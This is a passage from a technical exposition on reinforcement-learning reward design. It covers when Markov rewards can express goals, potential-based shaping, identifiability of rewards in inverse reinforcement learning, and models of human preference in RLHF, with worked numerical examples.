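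Few agents find the best policy in a complex task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, gives robotics as an example and concludes that a reward should also correctly rank the imperfect policies that a learning algorithm might produce. Pitis suggests that general goals may be so complex that every intelligent agent falls short of the optimum. In the optimizing MDP, the loss in utility is a linear function of the losses in value across states, so an agent that loses no value loses no utility. But an agent can lose less value than another and still lose more utility. The formula for R also contains U\*, so the designer has to know how good the best behaviour is before writing the rewards meant to produce it.

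For any policy that picks one action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others makes the policy optimal. Rewards can therefore express every task if a task only means making one such policy optimal, but not necessarily if it means something else.

### Tasks as sets or orderings of behaviour

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. For Russell and Norvig's grid, "reach the good exit quickly" identifies the best behaviour. It does not settle whether walking straight into the bad exit is worse than staying at the start forever. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three kinds of task:

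- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must have a higher value from the starting state than every other policy;
- a partial ordering of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which their returns must match.

The standard version of the first kind also requires the acceptable policies to tie for best, though a looser version lets their values differ. For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. Their two main examples, which Bowling and colleagues later named "steady state" and "entailment", each have two states and two actions.

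In the steady-state example, Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left state, where Bob starts, and action 1 in the right state. But Bob never reaches the right state if he takes action 2 in the left one. He would behave the same way under a policy that takes action 2 in both states, so no reward can make the acceptable policy better than that one. Bowling and colleagues point out that this task violates their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories they produce. Pitis excludes such tasks with a separate axiom.

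The steady-state example is a weak objection to Markov rewards. Alice could have a good reason to care about the right state, for example if someone might later place Bob there, but then the model should include a chance that Bob starts in that state. The two policies would then produce different histories, and giving a reward of 1 for each action Alice wants would distinguish them.

In the entailment example, Alice wants Bob to take different actions in the two states but does not care which action goes with which state. Suppose that Bob alternates between the states whatever he does. Let V₁₂ be the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and define V₂₁, V₁₁ and V₂₂ in the same way. Each value is a discounted sum of one reward from the first state and one from the second, so

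V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

The two sides contain the same four rewards in different pairs, so they are equal. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues show that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities avoids this contradiction.

Here the preferences do concern histories, and Bowling and colleagues show that they violate temporal γ-indifference. Alice prefers action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2, but a Markov reward with a positive discount requires the same ranking in both cases. The example has the same structure as the dinner and concert, where the value of a good concert depended on the dinner. It is more serious than the steady-state example because many ordinary aims are like it. For instance, Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express the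 task "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid if any direction will do and the state records only the robot's position.

### How often a reward function exists

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a reward function or proving that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight for each state and action is how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each requirement that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve the system. For a set of acceptable policies, the method only has to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The method needs rewards that can take any numerical value. If rewards are limited to a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, deciding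 whether a reward function exists is NP-hard, at least for orderings of policies.

They used this method to test random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. They drew 200 sets for each setting and varied six features of the environment or the task. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward. A match was less common for larger sets and for sets whose policies differed more. It was more common when the acceptable policies did not have to tie exactly.

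These tests show that inexpressible tasks are not rare, but they are weak evidence about the tasks people actually set, which are not random pairs of policies. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies. Two of them can rank above all the others only if they differ in a single state, because otherwise some policy that combines their actions would be at least as good as one of them. Only 8 of the 80 other policies differ from a given one in a single state, so a random pair has a 10% chance of meeting this condition.

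In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues increased the chance of slipping in Russell and Norvig's grid to 35%. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and used their method to design a reward for them. They then trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent quickly learned one of the two policies with the designed reward. It learned more slowly with the usual rewards of +1 and −1 at the exits, and ended up with slightly different behaviour. The result confirms that the method works, but the comparison favours the designed reward because Abel and colleagues calculated it from the policies they wanted the agent to learn.

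A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Suppose there are two states, and action 1 keeps the agent where it is while action 2 moves it to the other state. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. A reward for being in the first state achieves this. If the actions swap effects, she has to reward being in the second state instead. Abel and colleagues prove that no reward that depends only on the state expresses the task in both environments. A reward for the actions themselves would work in this case, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for such rewards too.

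### Constraints on averages

Designers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. A taxi company might want as many trips as possible while keeping average energy use within a budget. Bowling and colleagues study such an objective in an environment where an agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four histories. The agent maximises its expected first return, but its expected second return must not be negative. Any lottery that meets this constraint is better than any that does not. The following payoffs illustrate their argument:

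| History | First return | Second return |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −2 |
| LR | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 4 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 2 |

The agent prefers RL to LL because LL breaks the constraint. If each history is instead replaced by a lottery with an even chance of that history or RR, both lotteries meet the constraint. The agent then prefers the lottery with LL, because its expected first return is 5, compared with 2 for the one with RL. This reversal violates independence.

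The agent's preferences also violate continuity. The agent prefers RL to LR and LR to LL, so continuity requires some gamble between RL and LL to be exactly as good as LR. No such gamble exists, because any chance of LL, however small, makes the expected second return negative and the gamble worse than LR, while RL for certain is better than LR.

Maximising a weighted sum of the two returns, the first plus w times the second, cannot replace the constraint. The best lottery under the constraint is an even chance of LL or RR. If w is below 2.5, LL alone has the highest weighted return, and if w is above 2.5, RR alone does. At exactly 2.5, LL, RR and every mixture of the two have a weighted return of 5. The desired lottery is then optimal, but so is LL alone, which breaks the constraint.

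The difficulty is that the constraint applies to an average. If each run had to stay within the energy budget, the designer could add the energy used so far to the state and heavily penalize exceeding the limit.

### Aversion to risk

An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return, like the cautious agent in an earlier example, still gives each history a utility, so the four axioms hold. But its choices depend on its earlier rewards, which violates memorylessness. If it has earned nothing so far, it prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. If it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble, because the expected square root of its return is 10.268 with the gamble and 10.247 with the certain 5.

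Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can have returns equal to the square roots of the original ones, except when the original return never varies. This is because if two Markov rewards rank all endless sequences of states and actions in the same way, one return must be a positive affine transformation of the other. The result also rules out logarithms, exponentials and the other standard ways to model aversion to risk.

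Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. At γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three actions rank all endless sequences the same way as rewards of 0, 1 and 3, because later rewards are discounted too heavily to outweigh a difference at an earlier step. Yet no affine transformation turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 3. In practice γ is nearly always 0.9 or more, so the theorem applies.

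A more important limitation is that the theorem covers all sequences, including ones that cannot occur in the environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, only one route leads to each state, so the past can be worked out from the state. Skalse and Abate note that a reward on single steps can then express any transformation of the return. But the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

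Another way to model risk aversion is to subtract a variance penalty from the expected return. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. With a penalty of 4 times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and choosing the opposite scores 1. The best policy requires memory of the first reward, so no Markov reward on the original states can have this policy as its only optimum.

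Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the first reward to the state, which would allow a reward to make the right policy optimal. But a variance penalty also violates independence, and extra memory can't fix that. With the same penalty, a certain 2 scores higher than a certain 1. If the agent instead has a 50% chance of each prize and gets 0 otherwise, the scores are 1 − 4 = −3 for the 2 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the 1, so it prefers the chance of 1. No expected utility can produce both rankings. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) makes a similar distinction between objectives that are equivalent to an expected utility and objectives that violate the axioms, which cannot be equivalent to one.

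### Several goals at once

A self-driving taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its designer has a separate Markov reward for each goal and some rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on all of them. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. They compare this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and everyone maximises expected utility, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

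Many plausible rules are not weighted sums. One is to judge a policy by the goal on which it does worst. If one policy has expected returns of 10 and 0 on two goals and another has 0 and 10, both score 0 under this rule. Tossing a coin between them at the start gives expected returns of 5 and 5, so the mixture scores 5. Under any weighted sum, the mixture's value lies halfway between the values of the two policies, so it can't be better than both. The worst-goal rule therefore violates independence. Skalse and Abate show that, except in special cases, a reward on single steps also cannot express counting how many goals reach a target, maximising one return subject to a limit on another, or giving one goal absolute priority. Absolute priority violates continuity, and Shakerinava and colleagues represent it with a list of rewards instead of a single number.

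Whether such a rule violates independence depends on when the designer applies it. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) distinguish applying a utility function to the average return over many runs from applying it to each run's return and then averaging. In the coin example, the worst average return is 5. If the designer finds the worst return in each run before averaging, the result is 0 because the worst return is 0 in every run. This second rule satisfies independence because it gives each history its own utility. It still isn't a sum of step rewards, but computing it requires remembering only the returns so far.

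Some goals may not be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that two things can be compared only in some respect, and asks how one would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same currency. Someone who has no view about such a pair violates completeness. A designer can still write a reward function, but it will rank the pair, and the agent will act on that ranking even though nobody made the comparison.

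Vamplew and colleagues suggest leaving the choice to the user. In their example, a mining company considers a risky excavation that could cause it to break its contracts. The company knows the financial penalty but cannot say how much the damage to its reputation would cost. An algorithm could learn a policy for each of many possible costs. The managers could then choose between concrete plans without first putting a price on reputation, although the goals would still not be comparable.

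### Goals about what the agent could do

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" requires that returning remain possible, even if the agent never returns. That depends on the environment and on what the agent does. The same history could occur in an environment with a bridge back to the start and in one with no way back. Such an instruction therefore conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that goals are preferences between histories and make no reference to the environment.

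Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and prove that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in all environments, except in trivial cases where the reference to possibility makes no difference. In any one environment, the designer can list all the states from which there is no way back and penalise entering them. But reinforcement learning is most useful in environments the designer does not fully know, where making such a list is impossible. Modal tasks can also be safer. If a simulation underestimates some dangers, an agent that learned to stay away from risky states may cope better in the real world than one that only learned to avoid the accidents it met in training.

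### Putting the history into the state

The standard reply to many of these examples is that the designer chose the wrong state. In the entailment example, if the state also records Bob's last action, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever he switches to the other action. Bob then earns the most by always switching, which is what she wants. The exercise about the highest reward had a similar solution.

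A reward machine does this systematically. It is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, changes its internal state when certain events happen, and gives rewards that depend on that state. For a robot that must collect a parcel before visiting a customer, the internal states could be "no parcel yet" and "parcel collected". Reaching the customer gives a reward of 1 if the parcel has been collected and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov if the robot can observe the machine's internal state as well as its own position.

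Designers can also describe such tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a simple version in which designers can require an agent to achieve a condition, keep another condition true throughout, complete two tasks in order, or complete either of two tasks. Software turns each specification into a graph. Each edge of the graph is a smaller task in which the agent must get from one set of states to another without leaving a safe region.

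Memory helps only when the preferences depend on the past. However much the state contains, an agent that maximises expected return satisfies the four axioms:

| Preference | What fails | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | The same discount for every step | Yes, but a varying discount is simpler |
| Steady state | Policies matter only through their histories | No |
| Entailment | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, one remembered action is enough |
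| Limit on an average | Independence and continuity | No |
| Expected square root of the return | Memorylessness | Yes, if the state tracks the return so far |
| Variance penalty | Independence and memorylessness | Only in making the best policy optimal |
| Goals with no common measure | Completeness | No |
| Staying able to return | Goals make no reference to the environment | Only in a known environment |

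Temporal logic does not automatically solve the last case either. Skalse and Abate point out that its most common form, linear temporal logic, describes only what actually happens along a history, though computation tree logic can express many statements about what is possible.

### What the extra memory costs

The memory can become very large. Suppose each of ten steps has a reward of 0 or 1 and the designer cares about the square root of the return. Without a discount, the total so far has at most 11 possible values. At γ = 0.9, all 1,024 reward sequences have different discounted totals, so recording the exact return takes as many distinct values as recording the whole reward sequence. Haskell notes that if preferences can depend on the past in any way, the state has to grow with the length of the task.

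A larger state also makes learning harder. An agent that treats every combination of position and memory as a separate state has to learn what to do in each one. Approximation lets it apply what it has learned in one combination to similar ones, but it may then confuse cases that the memory was meant to distinguish. According to Vamplew and colleagues, algorithms based on the Bellman equation may need the state to include the history of rewards when the utility function is non-linear, because returns are then no longer additive.

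A correct description of the task may not be enough either. Ambadkar and colleagues describe an agent that must cross nine rooms by way of a region in the middle, which contains a trap it cannot escape. The specification is logically correct, but the agent may reach the region by entering the trap and then never reach the goal. Their program, AutoSpec, identifies where learning fails and changes the specification. It can shrink a region, add a stop on the way or look for another route. Every history that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original, but the reverse need not be true, so the agent may learn to avoid behaviour that the designer would have accepted.

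*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward for a whole trajectory can always be split into one term per step if the state identifies the full history so far. These terms are the history-dependent rewards of Bowling and colleagues, with the history moved into the state. With such a state, every utility function on finite histories has a Markov reward. Claiming that some reward on single steps represents an agent's preferences therefore adds nothing to the four axioms unless the claim also limits what the state may contain.

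The amount of memory an aim needs is more informative. In chess, the state has to include castling rights because they affect which moves are legal. In the entailment example, Bob's last action doesn't affect what happens next, and the state needs it only because Alice cares about it. Haskell's smallest memory contains only information of this second kind. An aim that needs one remembered action is almost local, but an aim that needs the whole history is local only in the formal sense that each state includes everything that came before.

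Abel and Ho suggest choosing between ways of expressing goals by weighing what each can express against how easy it is to compute. In their comparison, constrained, risk-sensitive and lexicographic objectives can all express more than a Markov reward. But many efficient algorithms work with Markov rewards, and Abel and Ho suspect that researchers adopted the discounted sum partly for this reason. If so, the discounted sum's wide use is poor evidence that people's goals have this form.

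## Different rewards for the same preferences over behaviour

When a Markov reward does express an agent's preferences between policies, other Markov rewards express them equally well. In the workshop, running a worn machine has a reward of 1 and repairing it has a reward of −2. At γ = 0.9, an owner who took the future into account rated running it at about −0.8 and repairing it at 0. If ratings of this kind replaced the rewards for all steps, repairing would have a higher reward than running, but the ranking of all policies would stay the same. This raises the question of whether the reward for a single step means anything by itself.

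### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general recipe for such alternatives. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and then adds a shaping reward to every step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the return, take a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

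[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. All the other potentials in the middle cancel in the same way, so the return changes by

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

With finitely many states the potentials are bounded, so if γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as n grows. The return of every infinite history from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The value of every policy from s₀ also changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies from that state stays the same. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the same potential preserves the ranking in any environment with these states.

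If a process stops after finitely many steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, so every final state must have a potential of 0. Suppose a designer gave the bad exit in Russell and Norvig's grid a potential of 3 and every other square 0, with γ = 1. Reaching the bad exit would then earn −1 + 3 = 2, more than the good exit's 1.

As an example, suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C and then finishes. Only the last step has a reward, which is 10. At γ = 0.9, the return from A is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Now give A, B and C potentials of 0, 3 and 6:

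| Step | Original reward | Shaping reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C to the finish | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |

The agent now receives a reward at every step, but the return is still 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.1. It also gains nothing by going back and forth between A and B. If it can step back from B to A, that step has a reward of −3, so the round trip from A has a return of 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

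Cruder bonuses lack this protection. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the paper, cites a bicycle experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, there is no discount, every step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it indefinitely. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as without a bonus.

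Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes it, for any other addition to the reward, there are some original reward and transition probabilities for which none of the old optimal policies remains optimal. A designer who knows the environment has a little more freedom, since *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an addition is then safe for every original reward exactly when all policies would be equally good under the addition alone. This condition is necessary because all policies tie when the original reward is 0 everywhere, and a safe addition must preserve the tie.

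### Potentials as forecasts

Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential. If each state's potential equals its value under the best policy, that policy's new value is 0 in every state. The expected reward is then 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any worse action, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. The alternative rewards for the workshop are an example, with the values 22.4 and 18.1 as potentials.

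If a designer knew these values exactly, the agent would have nothing left to learn, but the designer can often make a rough guess. Ng and colleagues tried one in a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. They set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total reward the agent will collect on the way there.

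Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why this helps. Several learning algorithms start with an estimate of each action's value and correct it with experience. Wiewiora proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same corrections throughout learning as an agent that receives only the original rewards but starts from estimates based on the potential. In the chain, the 2.7 for reaching B therefore has the same effect as an initial estimate based on the designer's opinion that B is on the way to something good. If that opinion is wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy is still the same.

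### Why the uniqueness theorem still holds

By the Markov Reward Theorem, an agent's preferences determine its reward function up to a positive factor. This is consistent with shaping, which allows endlessly many potentials, because the theorem requires more preferences than shaping preserves. It starts from preferences between lotteries over finite histories, which may stop anywhere. Shaping preserves preferences only between histories that run forever or reach a terminal state. If a history stops earlier, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in its return.

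In the chain, the history that stops when the agent arrives at B has utility 0 under the original rewards, so the agent is indifferent between it and the empty history. Under the new rewards its utility is 2.7, so the agent prefers it to the empty history. An observer could detect this difference by offering the agent a choice between the two histories, but not by only watching the agent complete the chain.

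Shaping therefore changes only how good it is to stop in each state, which is all that matters to the climber who cares only about altitude. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived the reward φ(s′) − φ(s) for such aims, which is purely a shaping reward with γ = 1. Shaping with −φ as the potential would cancel it and leave a reward of 0 for every step, which removes the climber's whole goal if the climb has to stop somewhere.

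In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trains an agent with a reward of this kind. The agent removes connections from GPT-2 small, an early language model, until only a small part that still produces a given behaviour remains, and it decides when to stop. The reward for each step is the increase in a potential, which is higher when fewer connections remain and lower when the remaining part reproduces the behaviour too poorly. Khadka calls this potential-based shaping and relies on it not to change the best result. Yet apart from a small penalty for wasted moves, there is no other reward whose best result it could preserve, because the potential is itself the goal. If the final potential were 0, as shaping requires, every sequence of useful moves would have the same undiscounted return.

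Shaping can change preferences even among endless histories in one case. Bowling and colleagues rank two policies by their totals after n steps, for all sufficiently large n. Suppose all rewards are 0 and an agent that starts in a state with a potential of 0 can move permanently to a state with a potential of 1. With shaping, moving gives a total of γⁿ after n steps, which is always above 0, so their rule ranks moving above staying put, but the two policies tie in the limit. For discounted returns, shaping can change the ranking under their rule only in such ties.

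### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless task with γ below 1, adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* treats this as a special case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In the workshop at γ = 0.9, adding 5 to every reward raises all values by 50. The repair's reward rises from −2 to 3, but this change of sign makes no difference to how the owner should run the workshop.

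Adding a constant c to every reward can change which behaviour is best if the agent can end the process, as it can in Russell and Norvig's grid. The potential of the final state must be 0, so adding a constant no longer counts as shaping. A history with n steps gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so the gain depends on the history's length. Suppose the owner may close the workshop for good and earn 0 from then on. With the original rewards, the owner should keep it open, since even a worn machine is worth 18.1. If we subtract 4 from the reward for every run and repair, all of these rewards become negative and the owner should close at once. If closing were not an option, the subtraction would not change which behaviour is best.

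The reward scale has a fixed zero, set by comparing a step with no step. This zero therefore affects what an agent does only if the agent can choose to take no step.

### What each kind of data can identify

When an observer tries to infer a reward function from data, many reward functions may fit. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward leave each kind of data unchanged. If a change leaves one kind of data unchanged, no amount of that data can distinguish the old reward from the new one.

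Besides shaping and multiplication by a positive number, their catalogue includes redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, running a machine in good order has a reward of 3 whatever happens. The reward could instead be 4 if the machine stays in good order, which has a probability of 80%, and −1 if it becomes worn. The expected reward would still be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.

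Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a given environment with a given γ, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Many more reward functions agree only on which policies are best. To construct one, we can choose any new value for each state, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve these values and all other actions fall short by any amount. For example, lowering the reward for running a worn machine from 1 to −1,000 leaves the best policy unchanged but turns a small mistake into a very large one.

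The results below for different kinds of data ignore rewards for steps that never occur. A fragment is a finite stretch of behaviour that can start and stop anywhere, while a complete history starts in an initial state and continues forever or until a final state.

| What the observer knows | Changes in the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
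| The policy of an agent that chooses noisily | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact returns of complete histories | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete histories | Shaping with the same potential at every start, and scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
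| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling, and in some environments other changes that keep the order of the rewards and their zero |

Preferences over lotteries on complete histories do not determine the potential, but the lotteries in the Markov Reward Theorem include histories that stop at any point, so preferences over them determine the reward up to scale. Comparisons of fragments also determine the potential, because fragments can stop at any point too. For example, a person who compares a single step with an empty fragment is judging that step's reward directly.

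It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. In the model of noise that Skalse and colleagues use, a person chooses the first of two fragments with probability

e^(βG₁) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are their returns and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose β = 1. If the person prefers a step to nothing 73% of the time, the step has a reward of 1, and if the figure is 88%, it has a reward of 2. Someone who never made mistakes would choose the step every time in both cases, and the observer would learn only that its reward is positive. The frequency of errors thus measures the size of a preference, as lotteries do in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

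An observer who knows only the order can give bad advice when chance is involved, as with the umbrella. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. People's errors may not follow the formula. If they don't, the observer would mistake a pattern in the errors for a fact about the rewards.

### The limits of inverse reinforcement learning

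Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000 and recognised that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The method also has to assume something about how the agent chooses. The simplest assumption is that it always takes a best action. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent may take any action but is more likely to take those with higher values.

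The ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward only in the same environment and with the same discount. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. If the agent is optimal and the observer knows all its best actions, the reward identifies the best policies but may misrank the others. Skalse and Abate show that these guarantees no longer hold if conditions change even slightly.

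First, the transition probabilities may change. An observer of the workshop might infer that running a good machine has a reward of 103 if it stays in good order and −397 if it becomes worn. This fits the behaviour as well as the true reward of 3, since 0.8 × 103 − 0.2 × 397 = 3. If the chance of wear rises from 20% to 21%, the expected inferred reward falls to 0.79 × 103 − 0.21 × 397 = −2, although the true reward is still 3. More extreme numbers could make this error arbitrarily large.

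Rewards that differ by shaping can lead to the same best behaviour at one discount but not at another. Under the alternative rewards from the start of this section, repairing a worn machine is best at every γ, because the best actions at γ = 0.9 have an expected reward of 0 and all other actions have a negative expected reward. Under the true rewards, an owner with γ = 0.5 should keep running the worn machine. The inferred rewards include the effects of the old discount, and an observer could not have detected this from the behaviour at γ = 0.9.

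These are worst cases. An observer who favours simple rewards would be unlikely to settle on 103 and −397, and the argument about transition probabilities applies only if rewards can depend on the next state. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But someone who plans to use the reward elsewhere needs one of these extra assumptions or sources of data.

A wrong assumption about how the agent chooses adds a second kind of error, which is sometimes harmless. For example, an observer who misjudges how noisy a Boltzmann-rational agent is will infer the wrong scale for the reward but still rank all policies correctly. Mistakes about γ are more serious. Suppose an owner with γ = 0.5 never repairs the machine, and the observer knows every reward except the one for repairs but believes that γ is 0.9. At γ = 0.9, never repairing is best only if the reward for a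 repair is about −5.4 or less, so the observer will conclude that it is, when the true reward is −2.

Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who found that inferring the reward together with the way the agent chooses always allows degenerate solutions, even for a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation. For example, an owner who never repairs a machine may consider repairs too expensive, or may badly want a good machine and always do the opposite of what would achieve it.

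### Ends and means

Even a perfect model of how the agent chooses would not show which things the agent wants for their own sake. If the steps of the chain have rewards of 0, 0 and 10, reaching B is only a means to the finish. Rewards of 2.7, 2.4 and 4 look like those of an agent that also values B and C. In complete runs, the two agents always make the same choices, including choices between lotteries. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that rewards that differ by shaping, as these do, still lead to the same choices when the transition probabilities change.

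Changing where the process stops distinguishes the two agents. If the run will end after one step, wherever the agent is, the first agent has no reason to move from A to B, while the second still earns 2.7 by doing so. Changing the discount can have a similar effect. Evidence to tell the agents apart therefore has to come from a situation in which the means no longer leads to the end.

In chess, a designer who wants to reward captures without changing the aim of the game can use the agent's material advantage as the potential, counting a queen as 9. This potential is 0 at the start, and the designer sets it to 0 when the game ends. Without a discount, capturing the queen has a reward of 9. If the agent then wins while still a queen ahead, the winning move has a reward of 1 − 9 = −8. The rewards over the whole game still add up to 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the agent's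 best strategy is the same as if it were rewarded only for the result, even though the individual rewards make it seem to favour captures and avoid giving checkmate.

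## Rewards learned from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences as data. Designers show people two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. A program then looks for a reward function that explains the answers, and an agent learns to maximise it. Nobody has to say what a single step is worth. Skalse and colleagues proved that enough noisy answers determine the reward completely, but their proof assumes that people compare segments by adding up the rewards inside them. If people judge segments differently, the program will fit the wrong quantity.

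### Adding up the rewards in a segment

Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this assumption in 2017. In their model, people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. If two segments have partial returns G₁ and G₂, a person chooses the first with probability

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂))).

This is the model of noisy choice that Skalse and colleagues use, with β = 1, written as a logistic function of the difference. The program adjusts the reward function, usually a neural network, to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

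Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all the influential work that followed made the same assumption. They object that partial return ignores where a segment begins and ends. In one of their examples, every step on a grid has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in one segment and two steps away from it in another. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random, although most people would surely prefer the first.

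The 2017 experiments already showed a sign of this. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the learned reward functions gave high rewards when a real reward was still to come.

### Regret and bootstrapped return

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Let V\*(s) be the value of state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a and then following the best policy. The regret of a segment is

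Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)],

with one term for each step. A term is 0 if the agent took a best action and positive otherwise. The same quantity with its sign reversed, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the advantage of the action, so some researchers speak of cumulative advantage instead of regret. If the environment involves no chance, the values in the middle of the segment cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

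The segment that heads away from the goal has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them.

In Marklund and Van Roy's model, people base their comparisons on the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V(end), their own estimate of the future return.

To compare the models, take two segments that start in the same state, with no discounting and no randomness. The first earns a reward of 2 and ends in a state from which the person expects a further total of −5. The second earns 0 and ends in a state from which the person expects a further 10. Suppose these expectations are correct and the second segment is the best possible, so V\*(start) = 10.

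| Quantity | First segment | Second segment | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 2 | 0 | First |
| Regret | 10 − (2 − 5) = 13 | 10 − (0 + 10) = 0 | Second |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Second |

Under the logistic formula, a person who judges segments by partial return chooses the first segment 88% of the time, while a person who judges them by either of the other quantities chooses it about twice in a million comparisons.

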